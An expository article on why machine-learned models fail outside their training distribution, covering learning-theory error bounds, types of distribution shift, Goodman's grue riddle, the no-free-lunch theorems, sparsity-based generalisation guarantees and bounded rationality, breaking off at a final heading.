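# Why statistical models fail outside their training distribution: bounded rationality and the limits of approximation

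## What a statistical model learns, and how the world can differ from its data

In machine learning, a statistical model is a rule for predicting one thing from others, such as whether an email is spam from its words, or what a house will sell for from its size and address. A computer program chooses the rule from many candidates because it fits a collection of past cases well. Spam filters, medical risk scores and language models are all made this way, and their accuracy often drops on cases unlike those in the collection. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a model from the company Epic that scores patients' risk of sepsis in hundreds of US hospitals and performed substantially worse than Epic had claimed.

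The fitted rule is an approximation because its makers had a limited number of cases and limited computing time. In that sense it is a product of bounded rationality, which means choosing as well as limited time, memory, computation and information allow. Under what conditions does a model that predicts well on one distribution of cases also predict well on another? When those conditions fail, what determines the errors it makes?

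### Fitting a rule to examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the setting with a newcomer to an island where papayas grow. The newcomer has never eaten one and wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. So the newcomer tastes some papayas and records the colour, softness and taste of each. Each record is an example, a pair (x, y) of an input x (colour and softness) and a label y (tasty or not). A predictor f guesses the label from the input. A loss function scores each guess, and the simplest gives 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

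Some process decides which papayas reach the market and how they taste. Learning theory represents this process as a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), called the training distribution. The risk of a predictor, R_P(f), is its average loss under P. For the 0-or-1 loss, this is the probability that f gets the next papaya wrong. Nobody knows P, so the learner can't compute R_P(f). It instead uses the average loss over the papayas already tasted, called the empirical risk, and picks the predictor that minimises it. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, and most training in machine learning is some version of it.

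The procedure can fail completely if the candidate functions are not restricted. A predictor that memorises every papaya in the sample and labels all others bad has zero empirical risk, but if half the island's papayas taste good, it is wrong about half the island's papayas. This is overfitting, and the usual protection is to fix a hypothesis class in advance, which is a set H of functions from which the learner can choose. For papayas, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest rectangles, rules under which a papaya is tasty if its colour lies between two limits and its softness between two others. Such a restriction is one form of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one function over another that fits the data equally well.

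Suppose H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, and one of them is never wrong. Call a rule bad if its risk exceeds some tolerance ε. A bad rule gets one random papaya right with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad rule gets the whole sample right is at most the sum of these probabilities over all the bad rules, and so at most |H| e^(−εm). Tasting log(|H|/δ)/ε papayas is enough to guarantee that this chance is at most δ. With a million rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, that comes to 369 papayas.

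The argument holds only if every papaya in the sample, and the next one, is drawn independently from the same P. This assumption is called i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Vapnik's 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* includes it in the definition of the problem, with inputs "drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution". The factor 1 − ε is a probability only under P, so a rule that passed all 369 tests on the first island may have any error rate on a second island where papayas ripen to other colours.

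The assumption can fail before a model is deployed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption. It would have done just as well on samples set aside for testing, because those came from the same skewed collection, but real patients would not have come from it.

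### Three errors under one distribution

Even where the i.i.d. assumption holds, a trained model falls short of the best possible one. Four functions help to say by how much:

- f_best has the lowest risk under P of any function whatever. (Its risk need not be zero, since two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different.)
- f_class has the lowest risk under P among the functions in H.
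- f_fit has the lowest average loss on the training examples among the functions in H.
- f_out is the function that the training algorithm actually returns.

The excess risk of the trained model is then a sum of three differences:

R_P(f_out) − R_P(f_best) = [R_P(f_class) − R_P(f_best)] + [R_P(f_fit) − R_P(f_class)] + [R_P(f_out) − R_P(f_fit)]

The first bracket is the approximation error. If the tasty papayas form a diagonal band on a chart of colour against softness, no rectangle will match it, however many papayas the newcomer eats. A larger hypothesis class shrinks this error. The second bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the learner ranks functions by their loss on a sample instead of their risk under P. More examples shrink it, and a larger class usually increases it. The third is the optimisation error, which arises because the algorithm stops before reaching the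 exact minimum. More computing time shrinks it.

Statisticians had long studied the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added optimisation error and set limits on the number of examples and the computing time. If examples are scarce, the learner has time to minimise the empirical risk almost exactly. If time is scarce, a rough minimum over many examples can be better than an exact one over few, because the empirical risk is only an estimate of the risk under P. They found that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each example, is a poor way to minimise the empirical risk but one of the best ways to reach a low risk under P in a limited time.

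The trade-off between approximation and estimation is a tendency with exceptions. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) cites results in which neural networks improve on both at once. The optimisation error can also be negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists all three terms as nonnegative, but a model whose training stopped early may have a lower risk under P than f_fit, because f_fit may have fitted the noise in the sample. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring optimisation error on the training data, where it cannot be negative. As a result, its three terms add up to an upper bound on the excess risk instead of its exact value.

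Maier and colleagues argue more convincingly that no real system is free of these errors. Networks have a finite size, datasets are finite and often biased, and developers frequently stop training early on purpose. But even if unlimited data, computation and model size eliminated all three errors, the result would be f_best, the best predictor for P, which might or might not predict well on other distributions.

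### When the cases in use come from another distribution

Let Q be the deployment distribution, the distribution of the cases that the model meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the risk in use as the risk in training plus a price for the change:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

The algebra is trivial but useful, because it isolates a term that more data from P does not systematically reduce. More examples from P help to lower R_P(f) and to measure it more precisely, while the bracketed term can stay the same or grow. It can also be negative, if the cases met in use happen to be easier than those in training. Any limit on its size has to come from an assumption about how P and Q are related, and the error bounds that theorists have proved for shifted data start from such assumptions.

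Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q, and out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are those drawn from a distribution other than P. Both terms are vague unless one also specifies what has changed.

A covariate is an input variable. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the rule that connects inputs to labels, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

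Under label shift, the proportions of the labels, P(y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. The standard example is diagnosis during an epidemic. Influenza causes the same fever in January as in July, but it is more common in January, so a fever is more likely to mean influenza then. Suppose that 90% of people with influenza have a fever and 10% of everyone else does. If 1% of people have influenza, about 8% of those with a fever have it. If 20% of people have influenza, about 69% of those with a fever have it.

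Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names in the United States. A model that learned to label a picture "soda" in one region will be wrong in another where people say "pop". A model's own users can also cause concept shift. The same textbook describes a hypothetical lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender uses footwear to make loan decisions, all applicants start wearing Oxfords, and footwear no longer predicts repayment.

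Authors use these names differently. For instance, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which is close to what most others call concept shift. Checking which quantity an author holds fixed is safer than relying on the name.

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of different groups in the data. For example, a telephone service might train a speech recogniser on its callers, of whom 90% are adults (group A) and 10% are children (group B). If the model's error rate is 2% on group A and 30% on group B, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If children later make up half the callers, the overall error rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, even though the model and its error rate on each group have not changed. The difference R_Q(f) − R_P(f) is the rise in group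 B's share times the gap between the two error rates, or 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 percentage points.

Testing the model on a million more calls in the old 90/10 mix would only confirm the 4.8% error rate, and could lead the company to buy the wrong product. A rival model that errs on 5% of calls from both groups would have a slightly higher error rate on the old mix, 5% against 4.8%, but a much lower one on the new mix, 5% against 16%. Training on more calls in the old mix might reduce the 30% error rate for children somewhat, but their errors carry only a tenth of the weight in the average that training minimises.

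With real data, the kind of shift can depend on which variables the inputs record. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, deliberately leaving education out of the inputs. Its predictions were correct for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland. Marylanders tend to have more schooling, and schooling affects employment, so two people with identical records had different chances of a job in the two states. A shift in the mix of education groups became a concept shift because the inputs did not identify the groups. When the researchers added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in P(y | x) as prevalent in tabular data, because of missing variables, and changes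 in P(x) as prevalent in computer vision, where people label images consistently.

To find the cause of a drop in performance, Cai and colleagues split R_Q(f) − R_P(f) into three parts. They train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from P or Q, then construct a distribution S over inputs common under both, giving the most weight to those the classifier cannot distinguish. Let r_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x when the labels follow P, and r_Q(x) its average loss when they follow Q. The first part is the change in the average of r_P when the input distribution changes from P to S, which is large when familiar but difficult inputs have become more frequent. The second is the average of r_Q − r_P over S, which isolates the effect of a change in how labels depend on inputs. The third is the change in the average of r_Q when the input distribution changes from S to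 Q, which reflects poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In one test on the census data, people aged 25 and under were over-represented in training, and the model reached 69% accuracy on the general population. Reweighting the existing records to match the general population raised accuracy to 80%. In another test, the training data contained nobody over 25, and accuracy was 66%. With no records of older people to reweight, the researchers had to add data from all ages, which raised accuracy to 73%.

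The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. When a training set has nobody over 25, Q has support outside that of P. Dive into Deep Learning describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture, because the training set had none. Covariate shift and concept shift cannot be distinguished in such a region. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that P fixes no rule from inputs to labels outside its support, so the rule under Q cannot be compared with one under P, and no sample from P can be used to estimate the change. Two countries that were alike in everything about people up to 25, but opposite in who has work after that age, could have produced the same training data and the same model.

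## Why past data alone cannot settle new cases (from 1946)

Any set of observations fits many rules, and some of those rules predict different next observations. Two countries with the same records for people up to 25, and opposite records for everyone older, are a modern example. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what could justify the belief that past patterns will continue. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1946 that even someone who is certain that they will still has to choose which patterns to extend to new cases.

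### Goodman's riddle

In *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), Goodman supposes that someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day. Every marble is red, so one expects the hundredth to be red. Now call a marble S if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are also S. If they support the prediction that the next marble will be S, they support the prediction that it will not be red, because it will be drawn after VE Day. The theories of confirmation that Rudolf Carnap, Carl Hempel and others had recently published gave equal support to the predictions that the hundredth marble would be red and that it would not.

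Goodman's other example is a machine that tosses up one ball a minute, of which every third is red. After 96 tosses, the degree of support for predicting that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red depends on what counts as one object. If each toss is a separate object, a third of the objects are red, and the degree of support is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 15%. If each run of three tosses is one object, all 32 objects have the same pattern and the degree of support is 1. Requiring the evidence to include every known detail doesn't solve the problem, because each toss has its own date, so no two tosses are the same at that level of detail.

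Goodman gave the better-known version of the riddle in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". Green seems simpler to us because its definition mentions no date, but Goodman argued that this depends on which colour words we treat as basic. He invented a second word, bleen, for things that are blue until that day and green afterwards. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", so green would seem more complicated to them.

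A formal measure of simplicity has the same problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. Switching languages changes this length by at most the length of a translator between the two, which hardly matters for very large objects. But green and grue differ only by a clause about a date, so switching languages can easily change which one is simpler. We therefore cannot apply the rule "choose the simpler hypothesis" until we have chosen a language, and that choice is an inductive bias. Observing more emeralds before 2030 will not help, because the two hypotheses agree until then.

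### The no-free-lunch theorems

Goodman's riddle compares one sensible rule with one strange rival. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) considered all the possible rivals together. He scored learners only on inputs absent from their training data, a measure he called off-training-set error. This amounts to testing under a deployment distribution Q that gives zero probability to every input already seen. He showed that under 0-or-1 loss, for any two algorithms A and B, there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions for which A has the lower expected error as for which B does.

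Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and must predict the other two. Those two can be labelled in four ways, and the learner must predict one of the four. The table gives the share of the two unseen kinds that each prediction gets wrong.

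| True labels | Predicts NN | Predicts NT | Predicts TN | Predicts TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| NT | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| TN | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| TT | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The same proof works for any number of unseen inputs. For each one, half of the remaining labellings make it T and half make it N, so any guess is wrong in exactly half of them. The average error rate over the unseen inputs is therefore also 1/2. This holds whatever the six tasted bowls were like and however the learner used them, so averaging over all 64 ways those six might have tasted still gives 1/2.

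Wolpert compares cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, the analyst trains each algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the one with the lowest error. Anti-cross-validation does the same but keeps the one with the highest error. Averaged over all targets, the two procedures have the same error on inputs outside the training set.

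The equality depends on the loss function. Wolpert found that some algorithms do have an advantage under squared error. In the oatmeal example, if tasty is 1 and not tasty is 0, a learner that guesses 0 or 1 for an unseen bowl has an average squared error of 1/2, while one that always guesses 1/2 has an error of 1/4. This advantage comes only from hedging and would be just as large without any data.

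Averages over all targets do not show how badly a learner can do on a single one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a theorem about the single-target case, which the course slides *No Free Lunch* state in full. It applies to any learner for a two-label task when the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a distribution on which some function has zero risk, but the learner has risk at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the choice of training sample.

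The proof takes 2m inputs, gives them equal probability and considers every way of labelling them. A sample of m examples covers at most half of these inputs, so the next input is new with probability at least 1/2. On a new input, the learner is wrong under half of the labellings. Its risk, averaged over all samples and labellings, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so at least one labelling has an average risk over samples that high. If the risk under this labelling reached 1/8 with probability below 1/7, its average would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, so the risk must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since written out the proof in a form that a computer can check.

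The condition on m is easy to meet. An image of 20 by 20 black-or-white pixels has 2^400 possible values, more than 10^120, and no dataset will cover half of them. The learner fails because the theorem places no restriction on the true rule. This happens even without distribution shift, since the training and test cases come from the same distribution.

Learning becomes possible when the set of allowed rules is restricted. Valiant (1984) had already shown in *A Theory of the Learnable* that a computer can learn some nontrivial classes of logical rules in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. A restriction can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a billion possible inputs. If the true rule is a conjunction such as "hot and not reeking", in which each attribute must be present, must be absent or does not matter, there are 3^30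 possible rules. The papaya formula log(|H|/δ)/ε, again with ε = 5% and δ = 1%, then gives 752 examples. If any function is allowed, there are 2^(2^30) possible rules and the formula gives about 15 billion examples, many more than there are inputs.

For infinite classes, theorists replace the count with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Wolpert showed that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample still do not ensure low error on inputs outside the training set. Guarantees based on the VC dimension bound the average error under P, to which rare inputs contribute little, so a rule can satisfy them and still be wrong about most of the inputs that never appeared in training.

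### Real tasks are not random functions

The average of 1/2 in the oatmeal table gives equal weight to all four labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that every unseen label is a fair coin toss, whatever the data so far. Nobody can learn anything in such a world, so all algorithms do equally well there. Wolpert had replied to earlier critics that users of an algorithm must show that the real world favours it, since some other unequal weighting would favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond, rightly, it seems, that equal weighting needs as much justification as any other, and that Wolpert has not given one.

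There is also evidence that real tasks are unlike random ones. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this from compression. Very few random strings have a description much shorter than themselves. The chance of saving 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million, however long the string. They then used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. If a network gives the correct labels high probability, those labels can be encoded in few bits, but the total must also include the bits that describe the network and the decoding program. Even with these included, the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, took up far less space than random labels would.

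Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks have a bias towards simple rules, and that this bias is useful well outside the field the networks were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the networks learned rules compressible enough to yield informative upper bounds on their error. The language model GPT-3 strongly favoured number sequences that short formulas can generate, and language models with random, untrained weights had a similar preference. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had earlier argued for a single universal bias towards simplicity and described an algorithm that, under reasonable assumptions, performs well on all compressible problems.

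This is a good answer to the claim that no learner can be better than another across the tasks people care about, but a much weaker answer to Goodman. One of the bounds that Goldblum and colleagues use limits a rule's risk to its training error plus the square root of (K log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n), where n is the number of examples and K is the length of the rule's program in bits. With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, a 1,000-bit rule that fits every example has a risk of at most 18.7%. Adding 20 bits that reverse every answer after a certain future date gives a new rule that fits the same examples and has a bound of 18.9%. Both bounds are correct for P, yet the two rules disagree about every case after that date. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish between tasks that a learner cannot learn and out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails.

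A weaker theorem, which needs no weighting of tasks, survives the objection. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm must therefore have an inductive bias. They add that many standard methods do not work from data alone. Empirical risk minimisation also takes a hypothesis class as input, and it has a justification relative to that class. Its expected risk exceeds the lowest risk in a finite class H by at most the square root of log|H|/(2n). A learner that instead picks the function with the most training errors has an expected risk within the same bound of the highest risk in the class.

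This justification depends on the i.i.d. assumption, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald say one cannot relax very far. The choice of class also needs a separate justification, which raises Hume's question again. Wolpert's later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) is compatible with this. In that paper, a learner's success on new inputs depends on how well its guesses align with the target functions that are actually likely, given the training data.

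### Rules that depend on few features

A model works under a new distribution only if its bias suits the relationship between P and Q. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a condition under which a preference for simple rules is enough. They begin with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs. In every training image the top-left pixel happens to be red, and in a new image it is yellow. Nobody seriously expects the network to start confusing cats with dogs, but the learning theory of the 1980s cannot explain why it wouldn't.

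Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule is x. The rival rule, x XOR y, has the same structure as grue, with the pixel's color in place of the date. It equals x when the pixel is red and the opposite of x when the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training images perfectly, and a network can represent the rival almost as easily as the intended rule.

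Aaronson and colleagues prefer the rule that depends on fewer features of the input. In their version of Goodman's riddle, an object has two features: the time t and a number e that is 1 for emeralds and 0 for sapphires. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on e, so they prefer it to the grue hypothesis, which depends on both e and t. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n available features.

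Their main theorem assumes that the true rule is k-sparse and that the learner considers only k-sparse rules. Let d be the VC dimension of the permitted rules on any fixed set of k features. The number of training examples needed is

m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted rule that fits all m examples has a risk of at most ε under P. It also has a risk of at most ε under any Q that agrees with P on the joint distribution of the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses. All other features can change in any way whatever.

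The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which k of the n features matter, and it is small. For five relevant features, it is about 35 when n is a thousand and about 69 when n is a million.

The proof adds one step to the usual argument for a single distribution. Whether the learned rule and the true rule disagree on an input depends only on the features that either rule uses. If those features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, disagreement is equally likely under both, so the bound for P also holds for Q.

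P and Q need to match on more than the features the true rule uses. Suppose the true rule is x1, and a second feature, x2, is always 0 in training. The rule x1 XOR x2 makes no training errors, but if x2 is always 1 in use, it is always wrong. The theorem therefore guarantees that the intended rule for cats and dogs will still work despite the yellow pixel, but it gives no such guarantee for the rival rule. Older bounds for shifted data, by contrast, include a penalty for any difference between P and Q that the hypothesis class can detect, and one changed pixel can make that penalty as large as possible.

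The relevant features need not match exactly under P and Q. Suppose any event defined by those features that has probability at least ε under Q is at least r times as probable under P as under Q. The guarantee then holds with ε replaced by rε in the formula for m, so r = 1/10 requires somewhat more than ten times as many examples. Aaronson and colleagues also cover noisy labels, which no rule fits perfectly. In that case, the error under Q is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest error any permitted rule can reach on P, and λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that a single permitted rule can reach. If opt is 2% and λ is 5%, the limit is 7% plus ε when the relevant features match exactly and 14% plus ε when r = 1/2.

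Counting features has a weakness because the count depends on how the data was recorded. If a file stores the sum and difference of two pixels instead of the pixels themselves, a rule that used one number now uses two. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version for rules they call subspace juntas, which have the form g(Wx), where W is a matrix that reduces the n inputs to k weighted sums. The distributions now have to match on the weighted sums that the true and learned rules use, and rotating the coordinates makes no difference.

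This generality requires a lot of data. If g can be any function, or even if it is one fixed function that alternates between 0 and 1 forever, the VC dimension can be infinite, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. For functions built from a fixed number of polynomial thresholds, which include many common neural networks, the researchers prove a finite bound on the VC dimension that grows in proportion to n. They also show that this growth is unavoidable in general. Going from a thousand inputs to a million can therefore multiply the data needed by about a thousand, whereas with individual features it would at most double.

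They tested the link between sparsity and shift on US census data from 2024. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The training and validation data covered 81,451 people from California, and the new distribution was 58,797 people from Texas. The inputs had 711 columns, many of them not obviously relevant to income. A penalty on the model's weights controlled how many columns it used. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners.

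| Columns used (average) | Balanced accuracy, held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

In validation on California data, models with 102 and 702 columns perform almost equally well, but in Texas the smaller model does better by more than nine percentage points. Most of the loss occurs among the models with the most columns, where the penalty is very weak. Above about 100 columns, the models also began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association, not a test of the theorem. They compared columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns joint distributions, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. Not knowing those features would also make the theorem's condition hard to verify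 in most applications.

The theorem also takes the list of features as given, and Goodman's objection applies to that list. If we replace e with a feature that equals e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards, the grue hypothesis depends on one feature and the green hypothesis on two. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their account requires a world already divided into distinguished features, such as sight and sound. The version with weighted sums does not remove this requirement. If t is the year, the single sum t + 1000e determines both t and e for any date in this century, so the grue hypothesis depends on just one weighted sum, and only a limit on the function g can exclude it.

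Whether a photograph shows a cat depends on thousands of pixels, and the rival rule uses at most one more. Sparsity therefore clearly favours the intended rule only if an earlier stage of processing has already turned the pixels into a feature like x. The theorem does not cover how a network would form such a feature, or why training would then settle on the sparser rule. Trained networks often rely on incidental features of their data. Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms for finding the relevant subspace as an open problem.

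Finally, the guarantee covers only changes in irrelevant features. If more than a fraction ε of the animals encountered in use belong to breeds whose relevant features never occurred in training, r is 0 and the theorem gives no bound on the error.

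## Bounded rationality and the limits of computation (from 1955)

The theorems so far give the number of examples a learner needs, assuming it can then find a rule that fits them. A computer can try a million candidate rules one by one, but not 2^128. A learner with plenty of data can therefore still fail for lack of time, memory or computing power. These limits also affect which approximation the learner finds, and so how that approximation behaves when the cases change.

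### Satisficing

Economists traditionally assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The American economist Herbert Simon objected that people rarely have the time or the mental capacity to find that option. In 1955 he proposed an alternative, satisficing, in which a person sets an aspiration level and then takes the first option that reaches it.

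*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of looking for the longest straw. One can measure every straw if there are only ten, but in a huge, disordered pile the sensible method is to draw straws at random until one is long enough. If one straw in fifty is at least 20 centimetres long, finding one takes about 50 draws, whether the pile holds a million straws or a billion.

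An aspiration level of 20 centimetres suits that pile. The search would never succeed in a pile where no straw is longer than 15 centimetres, and it might stop at a relatively short straw in a pile where most are longer than 30.

### The best program for a given machine

Simon's idea describes how people and firms behave but does not identify the best design for a machine with limited resources. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard for such a design in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They define an agent as anything that receives inputs and acts. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant. No real machine can do this, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that eventually finds the perfect move might take 10^50 times too long. Having the agent calculate how long to think does not solve the problem, because that calculation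 also takes time and is often harder than the original one.

Russell and Subramanian therefore leave the optimisation to the designer, who compares whole programs. Suppose the designer expects environment e with probability p(e), and program l achieves utility U(l, e) there when it runs on the given machine. The value of the program is the average

V(l) = Σ p(e) U(l, e),

and the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among all those the machine can run. This is much like choosing the function in a hypothesis class with the lowest risk under P. If the probabilities p(e) change, a different program may come out on top.

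Russell and Subramanian give the example of an agent with three decision rules. Rule A takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, rule B takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. At the deadline, the agent acts on the best rule that has finished. They prove that when the deadline is known, the best program runs only the rule with the highest expected reward among those that finish in time. The table applies their formulas to three kinds of deadline.

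| Program | Deadline of 7 seconds | Deadline of 6 seconds | Random deadline, 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Rule C is provably optimal for a deadline of 7 seconds. With a 6-second deadline, it scores zero and every other program in the table does better. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to tasks with a 7-second deadline.

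Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and must finish each one before the next arrives. When letters came about every 10 seconds, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network. The sequence also performed well when the researchers made arrival times more variable. However, each sequence was built to be optimal for the arrival times it was tested on, so the simulation does not show how well one would perform with arrival times that its designer had not expected.

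Russell and Subramanian construct programs that satisfy a weaker, asymptotic form of bounded optimality under any time constraints. This gives some protection against unexpected deadlines, but not against changes in the rules' rewards. They also consider agents that learn their rules from practice. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's reward is off by at most ε_q, the program is within ε + 2ε_q of the bounded-optimal one. The practice episodes have to come from the environments the program is meant for, which is the i.i.d. assumption in another setting.

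### When thinking has a price

Ortega and colleagues describe bounded rationality with a formula that includes both habits and deliberation. They start from random search, where finding an acceptable option takes 1/q draws on average if a fraction q of the options is acceptable. They require their measure of search effort to add up across successive stages, so narrowing the options to a tenth, and then to a tenth of those, takes twice as much effort as the first step alone. Effort must then be proportional to −log q.

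Let p0(x) be the probability that the agent would choose action x without thinking, called its prior policy. Let p(x) be the probability after deliberation, and U(x) the utility of x. The agent chooses p to maximise

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p0, which is zero if the agent keeps to its prior policy and grows as p moves away from it. The number β sets how cheap deliberation is. The solution is

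p(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, the agent follows its prior policy. As β grows, it comes ever closer to always choosing the best available action.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and experience has given it a prior policy that chooses the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. In a new situation, the first action has utility 0 and the second has utility 1. Ortega and colleagues show that the agent can apply the formula by drawing actions from the prior policy and accepting each with a probability that depends on its utility. The last column gives the average number of draws this takes.

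| β | Probability of choosing the second action | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 100 |

In the old situation, where only the first action earned a reward, an agent with β = 1 chose correctly 99.6% of the time and needed barely more than one draw. It relied almost entirely on its habits. Tests in the old situation would hardly distinguish it from an agent with β = 10, although the two behave very differently in the new one.

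More deliberation helps here only because the agent can recognise the second action's utility when it considers it. A trained classifier usually has no such check on its answers, and if its estimate of U is wrong in the new situation, a higher β makes it choose the wrong action more reliably. Deliberation also can't lead the agent to an action x if p0(x) is exactly 0, because p(x) is then 0 for every β. The formula also simplifies considerably by using a single number to represent every limit on the agent's resources.

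Machine learning rarely treats these limits explicitly. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, observe that boundedness seems to play no significant role in the standard theory. The closest equivalent is the hypothesis class, which limits what the learner can express but not how long it can compute. Bottou and Bousquet's analysis is an exception because it includes a separate term for optimisation error. Time limits are explicit in automated machine learning, where software searches through many learning algorithms and settings.

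The neglect may be partly because developers can often overcome a limit by spending more on data or computing. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a person has to learn from one lifetime of experience, while GPT-3 was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone talking without a break would need about 5,000 years to say that much. He adds that, for machines, more data is often easier to get than a good inductive bias. But more data from P does not fix distribution shift, and some problems cannot be solved with any realistic amount of computing.

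### Short rules that nobody can find

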